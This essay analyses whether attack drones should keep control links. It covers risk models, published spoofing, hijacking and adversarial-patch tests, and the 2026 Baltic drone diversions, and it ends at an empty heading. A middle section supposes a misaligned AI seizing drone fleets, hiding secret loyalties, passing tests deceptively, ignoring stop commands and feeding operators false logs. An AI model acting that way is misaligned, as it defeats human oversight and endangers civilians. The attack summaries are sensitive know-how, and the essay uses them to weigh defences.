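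Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and a person has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a loitering weapon, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault and mistook civilian equipment for enemy radar, the Harpy would be more likely to come across such equipment and attack it. Its operators could stop launching more but might not be able to recall those already in the air.

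A Harpy carries one warhead, as most of the drones in Ukraine do, so each can make only one wrong attack. The damage from a shared fault therefore depends on how many are flying when someone discovers it. With a steady stream of launches, the number that nobody can stop is

$$N = \text{launches per hour} \times \text{unreachable time in hours}$$

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones an hour. If each drone is out of contact only for the last 30 seconds of its flight, about eight cannot be recalled at any moment. If each flies for half an hour with no link, 500 cannot be recalled. Even if both kinds of drone ran the same software and made the same mistakes, a halt order would leave 60 times as many of the second kind still attacking.

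Scharre worries most that machines running identical software could all fail in the same way at the same time, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. He gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line.

A link is useful only if someone realises that something is wrong, which can take a long time. Scharre writes that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took eight minutes to discover that one crucial valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Most attack drones would have finished their flights by then.

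Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argues against requiring that a person be able to deactivate a weapon at every step. His *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Such a rule would require 40 operators, each watching one munition, and could push commanders towards unguided weapons that kill more civilians. His argument is much weaker for a drone that flies for half an hour.

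Work also describes how the Pentagon had to weigh whether to add a data link to LOCAAS, a small American weapon designed to search up to 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but defence leaders worried that it would attack the wrong targets, especially over larger areas or longer missions. Work writes that a data link could have solved this but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. The Pentagon never fielded the weapon. That option is easy to forget when the debate is only about whether to fit a radio, though an army fighting for survival is less likely to choose it.

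### A simple model

Four quantities are enough to express the basic trade-off. The values below are invented to make the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real drone.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Chance that a drone makes a wrong attack if nobody intervenes | 2% |
| r | Share of wrong attacks that people could stop over a link | 50% |
| p | Chance that an outsider seizes the fleet's link during an operation | To find |
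| f | Share of drones the outsider then turns | 80% |

Without a link, each drone is more likely to make a wrong attack, by e × r, because nobody can stop the mistakes that a link would have caught. With a link, an outsider turns an average share p × f of the fleet. Cutting the link therefore lowers the expected harm only if

$$p \times f > e \times r$$

With these values, e × r is 1 percent, and the two sides are equal when p is 1 percent divided by 80 percent, or 1.25 percent. The army does less harm on average by cutting the link if an outsider is more likely than that to seize it, and by keeping the link if seizure is less likely. The calculation ignores the few seized drones that would have made a wrong attack anyway.

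The inequality assumes that every misdirected drone does equal harm. An outsider who picks a drone's targets can probably do more damage than a random error would. If each seized drone did twice as much harm as an ordinary wrong attack, the threshold would fall to 0.625 percent.

The share of mistakes that people can stop, r, is the product of three chances: that someone notices the mistake in time, that the command gets through, and that the drone obeys it. If those chances are 80, 70 and 90 percent, r is about 50 percent. If jamming cut the chance of the command getting through to 10 percent, r would be about 7 percent and the threshold for p would be only 0.18 percent. An army gives up little by removing a link that hardly ever works. But a link that fails near the target may have worked well for the first 20 minutes of the flight, when an operator could still have called the drone back.

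Nobody has published a value of p for any army's fleet. Researchers have taken control of some drones in tests, so p isn't zero for every design, but those tests don't measure the chance of seizing a thousand encrypted military links at once. The model is more useful for identifying disagreements. Someone who favours cutting the link must believe that seizure is fairly likely, that a stop command would rarely work, or that a seizure would be far worse than its average suggests.

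### Equal averages, unequal dangers

With 1,000 drones and p at exactly 1.25 percent, cutting the link leads to ten extra wrong attacks on average. Keeping it carries a 1.25 percent chance that an outsider seizes and misdirects 800 drones at once, which also averages ten wrong attacks.

If the drones make mistakes independently, there will usually be about 4 to 16 extra wrong attacks, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. The risk of seizure nearly always leads to no harm but occasionally leads to a disaster. The standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes spread around the average, is 89 drones for seizure and about 3 for independent mistakes.

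Ten scattered wrong attacks are terrible for the people they hit, but the army can investigate them and the government will survive. Eight hundred drones under one hostile commander could overwhelm a capital's air defences or kill a country's leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the AI research organisation Forethought, notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Above some number of drones, a seizure is more than an attack and may let the outsider take over the state, but an average can't show where that number lies.

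The risk of a seizure accumulates over repeated operations. If the army ran 100 operations of this size, each with an independent 1.25 percent risk, the chance of at least one seizure would be about 72 percent.

The disconnected fleet is not necessarily safer, because its mistakes may not be independent either. Suppose the 2 percent error rate comes from a 2 percent chance that a software fault sends all 1,000 drones to the wrong targets together. Without a link, the army has a 2 percent chance of 1,000 wrong attacks. With a link, it has a 2 percent chance of 500 wrong attacks and a 1.25 percent chance that an outsider redirects 800 drones. Either way, the average is 20 wrong attacks, and there is a small chance of hundreds at once.

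*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when software agents share an AI model, adding more agents doesn't average out the harm from a bad model update, because the update degrades all of them at once. The paper is about finance and computer code, but the reasoning also applies to drones that share a recognition network.

An army can also reduce the danger of a mass seizure without cutting the link, by dividing its drones into groups with separate codes. If it splits the 1,000 drones into ten groups, and an outsider has an independent 1.25 percent chance of breaking each group's code, the average is still ten turned drones. The chance of losing at least one group rises to about 12 percent, but the outsider would have to break all ten codes to turn 800 drones, which is practically impossible if the chances are independent. The chances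 wouldn't be independent if every group used the same flawed radio, or if one computer stored all the codes, which was the risk Frankel admitted.

### What a misaligned AI or a small group could still seize

Forethought's study describes several ways a small group could gain control of an automated army using AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, planning and hacking. The weapons might already take orders from the group's leader. A developer might build in a secret loyalty. Hackers might break into many systems at once, disabling some and using the rest. The group might also secretly build its own force. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives much the same list but cites the Forethought work for it, so it isn't independent support.

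A misaligned AI could use most of these routes on its own behalf. Cutting the link blocks some of them completely but does not affect others.

| Route | Drone with a control link | Drone with no link |
|---|---|---|
| False commands by radio during the flight | Open if the outsider can get past the encryption | Closed |
| Commands from a hacked control station during the flight | Open | Closed |
| False satellite position | Open if the drone relies on satellite navigation | The same |
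| Altered software, loaded before launch | Open, but people may be able to stop the drone | Open, and nobody can stop the drone in flight |
| Altered target lists or maps, loaded before launch | Open, but people may be able to stop the drone | Open, and nobody can stop the drone in flight |
| Deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who launch | Open, but others may be able to stop the drone | Open, and nobody can stop the drone in flight |

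An intruder who can't reach drones in flight may instead target the computers that prepare them, and an AI that can help write the drones' software has little reason to break into a radio link. Forethought warns that the crucial time to prevent a secret loyalty may be long before an army buys anything, because AI systems inside the developer could already be compromised and could work hard to pass the army's tests.

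Disconnection still has some value because the army has more time to protect what it loads before launch. Engineers can spend weeks on the ground examining software and comparing target lists with signed copies, while a radio link has to withstand attack for the whole flight. Cutting the link also keeps an AI that breaks in late from using drones already in the air. The benefit is greatest when the intruder appears suddenly and the stored software is clean.

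*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that human operators limit traditional weapons because each can control only one drone and may refuse an unethical order. To use a thousand fibre-optic drones, a coup leader would have to persuade or deceive many of their thousand pilots. If one officer can launch a thousand self-targeting drones, that check is gone, whether or not the drones have radios. Forethought therefore recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should use several independent suppliers. Separate suppliers would also make it less likely that one flaw affects every drone.

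### When the fault is already on board

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares a badly behaved AI model to a faulty car, which the manufacturer can recall and repair, but adds that a smarter misaligned AI might fake good behaviour and gain power later. A recall works for cars because their owners can stop driving them. An army that discovers corrupted software can likewise ground the drones it hasn't launched, but it needs a link to stop the ones already in the air.

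Suppose the army from the earlier example launches 1,000 drones an hour on half-hour flights, all with the same corrupted target list. The first drones strike after 30 minutes, and someone identifies the fault 15 minutes later. By then 750 have taken off, of which 250 have struck the wrong targets and 500 are still flying. Halting launches keeps the hour's remaining 250 on the ground, with or without a link to the drones in flight. A perfect stop command would also stop the 500 in flight, limiting the wrong attacks to 250 instead of the 750 that would occur without a link.

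Testing should catch some faults earlier, and an army could give new software to a few units before the rest. Both measures work less well against deliberate corruption, which might stay hidden until a set date. The tests may also be compromised. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, warns that poisoned training data can simultaneously affect the systems that build, defend and test a program. If an army trained its targeting software and its testing software on the same poisoned pictures, both could make the same error, and the tests could miss it.

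We can add this to the model. Let s be the chance that someone corrupts the fleet's software before launch, and let a be the share of corrupted drones that a stop command would halt. To keep the sum simple, assume that corruption turns the same share of drones, f, as a seizure does. Cutting the link now lowers expected harm only if

$$p \times f > e \times r + s \times f \times a$$

If s is 1 percent and a is 50 percent (both figures are again invented), the threshold for p rises from 1.25 to 1.75 percent. The link is more valuable because it is the last defence against corruption that nobody caught on the ground. If a is zero, the threshold goes back to 1.25 percent.

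The value of a stop command depends mainly on whether it passes through the corrupted software. If the drone's main computer processes the command, whoever altered the program could also have programmed it to ignore the command. Operators would press the button and see no effect, or even a false confirmation. A separate receiver that can cut the motors without going through the main computer would still work. It would need its own protection against tampering, and Allen and Levin concede that their missile scheme, too, works only if nobody has tampered with the electronics.

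Some writers expect an advanced AI to resist a stop command without anyone having programmed it to. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) calls this the "stop button problem" and gives the hypothetical example of a weapon ordered to "defend at all costs" that disregards a recall because stopping would conflict with its mission. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that a sufficiently advanced AI might get around any control that stood in its way. These warnings are a reason to put the abort outside the main software before armies install something more capable than the trackers and object recognisers known from Ukraine. Those systems don't have goals of this kind, so the warnings give no reason to expect a Molniya to defy its operators.

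Even an independent abort depends on people knowing when to use it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical nuclear command system that shows its operators flawless logs and security checks while its decisions move towards a launch. Drone commanders who get all their information from a compromised system would be in the same position. They would need another view of what the drones were hitting, such as video from aircraft running different software.

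Frankel wanted to separate the people who launch missiles from the people who can destroy them in flight, except at the level with legal authority to order a launch. A defence ministry that held the stop code for its drones could likewise stop an attack by a rebellious general. But if plotters obtained the code, they could ground the drones defending the government while keeping their own in the air, much as a network's owner can switch off drones that depend on its service. Dividing the code among several officials would make that harder, but gathering enough of them could take longer than the drones' flight.

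## Laboratory tests: taking over or misleading a drone

Researchers have been taking over and misleading single drones in controlled tests for more than a decade. In most of these tests, they attack satellite navigation, the control link or the onboard camera. What the attacker needs varies greatly from test to test.

### False satellite positions

In June 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security invited a University of Texas team to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico to try to spoof a drone. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a Hornet Mini, an unmodified helicopter drone about 1.5 m long, similar to those police use. It hovered on autopilot about 18 m above the sand. From a hilltop 620 m away, the team transmitted false GPS signals that matched the real ones so closely that the drone's receiver started following them with no obvious sign of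 an attack. The false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so the autopilot took it down. The aviation news service AIN (2012) reports that a manual override stopped the descent 10 feet (3 m) above the ground; without a link to its operator, the drone would have crashed.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) presents the team's GPS spoofing of a drone as the first public success of its kind. An Iranian engineer had already claimed that Iran captured a CIA drone in December 2011 by jamming its link and then spoofing its GPS. Shepard and his co-authors call the Iranian claims highly questionable because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to fake. The claims would be more plausible if the drone's makers had programmed it to switch to civilian GPS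 when the military signals were jammed.

The Texas team briefly controlled the Hornet Mini in three dimensions, but the spoofing operator constantly had to know the drone's true position to within metres. According to Shepard and colleagues, crashing a drone this way isn't difficult, but steering it precisely is. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers could each build a comparable spoofer from scratch with a year's work. An AI system with the same expertise might make that skill much more widely available, but somebody would still have to put a transmitter within range of the drone.

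Later tests had mixed results. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) describes an attempt to spoof a DJI Mavic 2 Pro, a popular consumer drone, using simpler false signals that weren't synchronized with the real ones. The drone didn't accept the false signals indoors or outdoors, although the operator's controller displayed the false location indoors, where no real signals reached the drone. The researchers inferred that DJI had fixed a weakness that earlier studies exploited. A more precise spoofer like the Texas team's might still have worked.

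Autopilots can also compare each satellite reading with the position they expect from the drone's motion sensors, and reject it if the gap is too large. If the limit is 5 m, a sudden jump of 30 m fails the check, but a series of small shifts can pass, because each accepted shift moves the expected position too. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) reports a simulation in which false readings moved an autopilot's estimated position by tens of metres within seconds without failing its check. The attacker had to keep predicting the autopilot's estimate. The false values were also fed directly into the autopilot's software, so the simulation left out the difficult step of transmitting them to a moving drone.

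*Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (2024) describes a similar attack on a real quadcopter flying indoors, which got its position from motion-capture cameras rather than satellites. False camera data pushed the drone about a metre off course into a safety net, and the researchers had to switch it off.

The spoofing that aircraft now encounter around the world most often makes them appear to fly in circles. In *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) simulated how several patterns of this spoofing would affect a drone. Some made it crash, and an independent source of heading helped prevent crashes.

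### False commands

Researchers have also taken over drones through the control link, and the review *SoK* (2019) covers several cases. Older drones from the French company Parrot used open Wi-Fi, so an outsider could disconnect the owner and connect instead. Researchers took over other drones, including a $30,000 model used by police departments, by recording genuine commands and playing them back.

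Some weaknesses were in shared standards such as MAVLink, a messaging protocol that many drones and ground stations use. *MAVSec* (2019) reports that MAVLink had no encryption or authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could insert commands. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019) adds that an outsider could take control while the ground station still appeared to be in charge. The operator then wouldn't know to abort.

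Encryption scrambles a message so that outsiders can't read it, while authentication lets the drone check who sent it. Typically, the drone and the ground station share a secret key. The ground station uses the key to compute a short code from each command and a running message number. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ or it has already seen that number.

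Encryption alone doesn't necessarily stop a playback attack. An outsider can record an encrypted command to turn left and resend it without being able to read it, and the drone may turn left again. The message number prevents this. Guessing the code is also impractical, because with a 64-bit code, an outsider making 1,000 guesses a second for half an hour would have about a one in ten trillion chance of getting a command accepted.

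Parrot's newer drones require a password, and according to *SoK* the older attacks don't work on them unless the password leaks. Authentication doesn't stop jamming or an intruder in the ground station, which holds the real keys. *MAVSec* suggests that authentication can help against a blocked link, but this can only be true if the attacker blocks the link with false messages rather than noise.

Flying autonomously does not protect a drone that still has a radio. In *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024), Mekdad, Acar and colleagues disrupted the flights of a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, by jamming or hijacking it. Both methods worked in autonomous and piloted flight.

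### Misleading the camera

A drone with no receiver still has a camera, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tried to mislead the software behind it.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested consumer drones that follow a person. These drones maintain their distance by keeping the person the same size in the picture. When the person opened an umbrella printed with a computer-designed pattern, the box that the tracking software draws around the person shrank to cover only part of the pattern. A smaller box normally means the target has moved away, so the drone flew closer. If a drone starts 12 m away and the box shrinks to half its height, it has to approach to 6 m before the box regains its original size.

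In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound instead. Many camera drones have a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the picture steady. Sound can disturb the mount's motion sensor, so the mount corrects for movement that isn't happening and swings the camera. In the tests, this made the tracker switch from one person to another nearby. The attacker needed an identical mount to study beforehand and a second target close to the first. For the flight tests, the team also attached a device to the drone.

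Other researchers tried to stop recognition software from detecting a vehicle at all. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) put printed decals on model vehicles and photographed them to scale, as if from the air. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report tests with large printed sheets on real cars and credit the field results to an earlier study. The designer of the sheets had full knowledge of the detector, which an enemy wouldn't normally have. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes camouflage on a 1:18 model vehicle.

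| Test | Simulation or digital images | Physical test without flight | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, Xie and colleagues | Average success score of 54% across four known trackers | The two best patterns drew a hand-carried drone to within 0.5 m every time | DJI Mini 4 Pro: within 9 m in 6 of 10 flights, no crashes; DJI Neo: 6 crashes in 10; HoverAir X1: 8 in 10 |
| Sound, Li and colleagues | Tracker switched target in 75% of trials, and switched or lost it in 94% | 81% and 97% | 6 and 8 of 10 |
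| Roof decal, Shrestha and colleagues | 12%, seen from nearly overhead | 0 of 21 photographs | Not tested |
| Roof sheet, Woo and Lee | Detector's confidence 54–73% lower | 66–80% lower, from 40 m up | 25–49% lower in sunlight, from a drone at 60 m |
| Camouflage, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* | Higher than in the physical test | 66–73% | Not tested |

The flight results are the most relevant, but they come from only ten trials. Six succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 26 to 88 percent. Li and colleagues report an overall physical success rate of 95.5 percent, but only those ten of the 110 trials took place in the air, and that rate includes lost targets as successes.

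The umbrella's perfect score on the ground came from tests in which an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella until the box was back to its original size, which only approximates what the drone would have done by itself. Against the three commercial drones, whose software the team hadn't studied, only one of the printed umbrellas worked.

The decals' failure in 21 photographs is no more conclusive. If a decal works with probability p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is

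$$(1-p)^{21}$$

which is still 5 percent when p is 0.133. The photographs therefore can't rule out the 12 percent success rate from the simulation. One decal did work, in a photograph taken from closer than the range the team had set. Height seems to matter a great deal. Against software that labels every pixel in a picture, the decal's simulated success rate fell from 69 percent at 19–30 m to under 4 percent at 50–63 m, as fine detail in the pattern blurred.

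Shrestha and colleagues also found that between half and nine tenths of the decals' apparent success against detectors came from having any object of that size on the vehicle. A study that doesn't subtract this effect may credit the pattern with what comes from covering part of the vehicle. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's confidence by 29 percent, compared with 73 percent for the best designed pattern. Lower confidence also doesn't always mean that the detector misses the car.

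Map-matching navigation has had less realistic tests. Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, tested it on a ground robot and a drone, each with 500 stored pictures. The computer was from the same Nvidia family as the one in the Zaporizhzhia drones. False data increased the position errors of both machines. In a separate test on street images, the share of correct first matches fell from 85 to 47 percent according to the results table, though the paper's text gives a larger drop. But Li and Shang put the false data inside the onboard computer, and an intruder with that much access could probably change the destination directly.

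Two other studies altered images digitally. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) covers both attacks on camera-based place recognition and detectors meant to limit the damage. In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026), changes to recorded drone video made a tracker drift off its target and never recover it.

None of these experiments misled map matching by changing the ground, which would be much harder. At 500 m, a drone camera with a 90-degree view captures a square kilometre. Altering a tenth of that area would mean covering about 14 football pitches, and the drone could still correct its position at the next landmark.

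### One drone or many

An umbrella misleads the drone that is following the person carrying it, and a decal hides one vehicle. Anyone can copy the design, and it may work on every drone running the same software, but someone has to put each copy in the right place.

An attacker can reach many drones with much less effort by exploiting a flaw in a link they share. If a thousand drones accept unauthenticated commands in the same format, an outsider can use the same attack on every one within radio range. If they all depend on one network or ground-station program, the outsider may not need to be near any of them. Attacks on shared links would suit a misaligned AI far better than the camera attacks, because it can copy software more easily than it can put a physical object, such as an umbrella, in front of a drone's camera.

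*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a simulation in which false satellite positions shifted eight drones by about 10 m. The drones could not detect the shift by comparing positions with one another, because all eight had shifted together and the distances between them still looked right. Giving four of the drones an independent fix on their true position exposed the shift and let all eight work out where they were to within half a metre.

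A false satellite signal can push many drones off course, but sending each one to a chosen target would require the attacker to track every drone's true position. Spoofing is therefore a more plausible way to divert a fleet than to take control of it. No one took control of a large fleet in these studies, so it is still an inference that an attack that works on one vulnerable drone would work on a thousand.

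### What carries over to war

The test drones were mostly civilian, and the distances were short. *Fast, Reliable, and Secure Drone Communication* (2021) notes that encryption makes military drones relatively difficult to spoof. This is more reassuring for expensive reconnaissance drones than for the cheap drones in Ukraine, many of which contain commercial electronics.

The camera attacks probably transfer worst to attack drones. With a camera that has 10 pixels per degree, an umbrella 1 m wide covers about 48 pixels at 12 m, but only one pixel at 500 m, where terminal guidance may take over. An attack drone flying at 60 km/h covers the last 12 m in less than a second, so the pattern has almost no time to mislead the drone once its camera can resolve it. Drawing the drone closer would also be a poor defence against one that is trying to hit its target. The sound attack works only on drones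 with a stabilised camera mount, which a cheap FPV drone with a fixed camera doesn't have. An inflatable tank, visible from much farther away, is a more promising way to mislead an attack drone than any of these patterns.

The defenders in these tests didn't adapt, but Parrot, and apparently DJI, fixed known vulnerabilities. Russia and Ukraine change their drones constantly, so a published takeover may stop working before anyone can use it in combat. But attackers adapt too, and armies have good reasons to keep their best methods secret, so the lack of a public takeover of a modern military drone is weak evidence that nobody can do it.

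On the four-step scale, all the control-link takeovers involved radio-controlled drones. None of these sources reports a takeover of a cable-controlled drone, through either the fibre or the pilot's ground station. The tracking tests come closest to covering attack drones that steer themselves at the end, but they used drones designed to follow people. For drones with no operator link, researchers have tested separate functions, such as object recognition and map matching, but none of these studies attacked a complete drone of this kind. The claim that such a drone is harder to take over in flight is inferred from its lack of a command receiver, not from an experiment.

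## Case reports from 2026: the Baltic diversions and the Starlink cut-off

In 2026, interference affected far more drones than any laboratory test had. Ukrainian long-range drones that nobody was steering ended up in NATO countries, and Russia lost the satellite internet that its pilots used to steer some of its drones.

### Ukrainian drones over Finland and the Baltic states

Ukraine attacks Primorsk and Ust-Luga, Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, with one-way attack drones. The drones' route passes close to several NATO countries, and from March some crossed those countries' borders (Hallam, 2026, *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*).

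- 23 March: A drone crashes in southern Lithuania, probably on its way to Primorsk. OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* notes that Lithuanian radar did not detect it.
- 25 March: One drone hits the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia without interrupting the electricity supply. Another comes down in Latvia's Krāslava district.
- 29 March: Two drones come down in south-eastern Finland, and Ukraine apologises, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026).
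- 7 May: An oil depot in Rēzekne, eastern Latvia, catches fire. Firefighters find four damaged tanks, all empty, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace*.
- 15 May: Helsinki Airport closes for several hours because of a drone threat, though the Finnish military later says that no drone entered the country.
- 19 May: A Romanian F-16 shoots down a drone over Estonia, about a quarter of an hour after it crosses the border. This is the first missile that NATO's Baltic air patrol has fired in defence of the alliance, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026).
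- 8 June: A French jet shoots down a drone over Latvia, as UNITED24 Media's *Russia is redirecting Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace* (2026) reports.
- 11 November: At least four drones enter the Baltic states, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. NATO jets over Lithuania try twice to shoot one down and fail both times, as the headline of Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) records.
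- 27 November: A drone briefly crosses into Latvia, and an interceptor drone sent after it returns without identifying it, according to Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*.

Estonia has published the most complete count. Its defence minister, Martin Herem, said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days and that six had fallen in Estonia (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Thousands of drones attacked nearby Russian targets over the same period, so even if the total was only 2,000, fewer than 2 percent strayed into Estonia. The true number may be higher, because Estonian radar detects objects below 100 m only intermittently.

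On those 12 days, an average of more than three drones a day crossed the border. This clustering suggests a shared cause, such as a strong transmitter, rather than faults in individual drones. But a heavy raid would also produce more faulty drones, so the clustering isn't conclusive.

The drones had their greatest political effect in Latvia. The damage at Rēzekne was slight, but the drones had flown more than 40 km into the country unimpeded. The defence minister left office on 10 May. Prime Minister Evika Silina then lost a coalition partner, and with it her majority, and announced on 14 May that she would resign. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) describes deep coalition tensions over national security, so the drones triggered the crisis but were not its only cause.

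### How a false position moves a drone

A one-way attack drone with no operator follows a stored route. Its autopilot compares the position from the satellite receiver with that route and steers to close the gap. If false signals add an error e to the position, the autopilot brings the reported position back to the route, and the drone itself ends up at

$$\text{true position} = \text{route position} - e$$

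Suppose a drone is flying north through Russia, 20 km from the Estonian border, and false signals make it appear 30 km east of its true position. The autopilot turns west until the reported position is back on the route. The drone is now 30 km west of its route and 10 km inside Estonia, while its instruments show it on course. Latvian experts cited in Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* say that Russian spoofing changes the path gradually. Simulations had already shown that a slow change is less likely to fail the autopilot's checks.

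A jammed drone has to estimate its own movement. If it flies by compass and airspeed alone, a crosswind of 20 km/h will carry it 20 km sideways in an hour. The wind determines the direction of drift, so the jammer's operators can't choose where the drone goes.

A spoofer can make drones drift west by adding an eastward error to the false signal. Bringing one down on a particular building is much harder, because the spoofer must also track the drone's true position, as in the White Sands test, and either know its stored route or keep correcting the signal.

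It isn't clear which transmitters affected these drones. C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports a Lithuanian count of 36 spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three at the start of 2025. It puts their reach at 450 km. But Auvere is about 700 km from the Kaliningrad coast, and the curve of the Earth limits the reach further for anything flying low. The Latvian defence ministry told the trade site Army Technology that the Krāslava drone was flying at about 500 m. With a transmitter antenna 100 m above the ground, the radio horizon for a drone at that height is

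$$4.12 \times (\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{500}) \approx 133 \text{ km}$$

The same formula gives 453 km for an airliner at 10,000 m, so the published reach probably applies to airliners. The drones that hit Estonia and eastern Latvia were more likely affected by transmitters closer to their route, perhaps ones protecting the oil ports.

Ukraine is responding with drones that rely less on satellites. C4ISRNET mentions newer long-range models with cameras, inertial navigation and antennas that filter out false signals. Map-matching could reveal that a drone was over the wrong country. The incursions continued into late November, but these accounts don't identify the models that strayed.

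### Aimed or thrown off course

In most cases, Ukraine and the Baltic governments agree that the stray drones were Ukrainian and that Ukraine didn't intend them to cross the border. The evidence of Russian interference in the area is strong. Estonia's military reported heavy spoofing and jamming during the incident on 19 May. It is less certain why any particular drone strayed. Herem listed mistakes in setting the route as a possible cause alongside Russian interference. He had no confirmed explanation for the drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia.

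The dispute is over whether Russia sends the drones into NATO countries on purpose. Three days after the Rēzekne strike, Ukraine's foreign minister said investigations had "proved" deliberate diversion. Yet on 27 May Reuters cited a Ukrainian military source as saying that an investigation into how Russia was making the drones veer off was still under way. The foreign ministry's spokesman said Ukraine had intelligence to support the accusation, but Reuters' article gives no details of it. Russia denies steering the drones and accuses the Baltic states of letting Ukraine use their airspace.

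Other assessments are more cautious. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and considers navigation errors more plausible in most cases. After an earlier drone strayed into Estonia in August 2025, the head of Estonian military intelligence said that Russia was jamming to protect its own strategic sites and was not targeting Estonia, according to TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia* (2025). An Institute for the Study of War analyst quoted in Newswav's *How Ukraine and Russia's drone war spread into Europe* thinks the diversion could be accidental or deliberate.

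The Baltic figures can't settle whether Russia chose the direction in which the drones strayed, because they include only drones that entered the Baltic states. Interference that scattered drones at random would send some west into Estonia and others east, deeper into Russia, where Estonia would not count them. A large surplus of drones straying west would suggest that Russia was choosing the direction. Even then, its motive might be to keep explosives away from St Petersburg rather than to embarrass Latvia. Russia's air defence forces probably have some of the missing data, and Ukraine may too, if its drones report their position in flight.

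A senior Swedish military source gave Reuters a different explanation for why so many drones cross the border. He said that Ukraine deliberately flies them close to the border because Russia wouldn't want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. If he is right, an error of a few kilometres would be enough to take a drone into Estonia, without Russia deliberately directing it there.

Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* argues that Russia violated the Baltic states' sovereignty whether or not it meant to, because its interference caused the drones to enter. It says intent does matter to whether Russia used force against those countries, and adds that Russian operators must have known the risk by May, after what happened in March.

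### The two drones at Rēzekne

Two drones hit the same oil depot in Latvia, which is the best reason to suspect that something selected the target. Early accounts said one had crashed elsewhere, but BB.LV's *The second drone has been found* (2026) reports that police traced both to the depot the next day. Ukraine was also attacking oil depots in Russia.

Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian military's centre for autonomous systems, suggested that the drones had an early form of AI and mistook the tanks for similar ones in Russia. If so, Russian interference brought the drones to Latvia and their own software chose what to hit. But he was speculating, and Latvian officials had no direct confirmation.

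Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, had said the opposite a day earlier. Asked in an interview about drones that choose their own targets, she said the two examined drones "were found not to be those type of drones" (Schifrin and Kopelev, *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets*). Her answer deserves more weight because she was referring to an examination of the wreckage, while he was relying on a resemblance between tanks. But the findings are classified, so outsiders can't check them.

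The drones could have come down together because they had the same stored destination and received the same false position. That wouldn't explain why they came down at an oil depot. The location could be a coincidence, or Russia could have aimed them there, although empty tanks would be a strange target for anyone able to steer drones that precisely.

### Whether Ukraine could have stopped them

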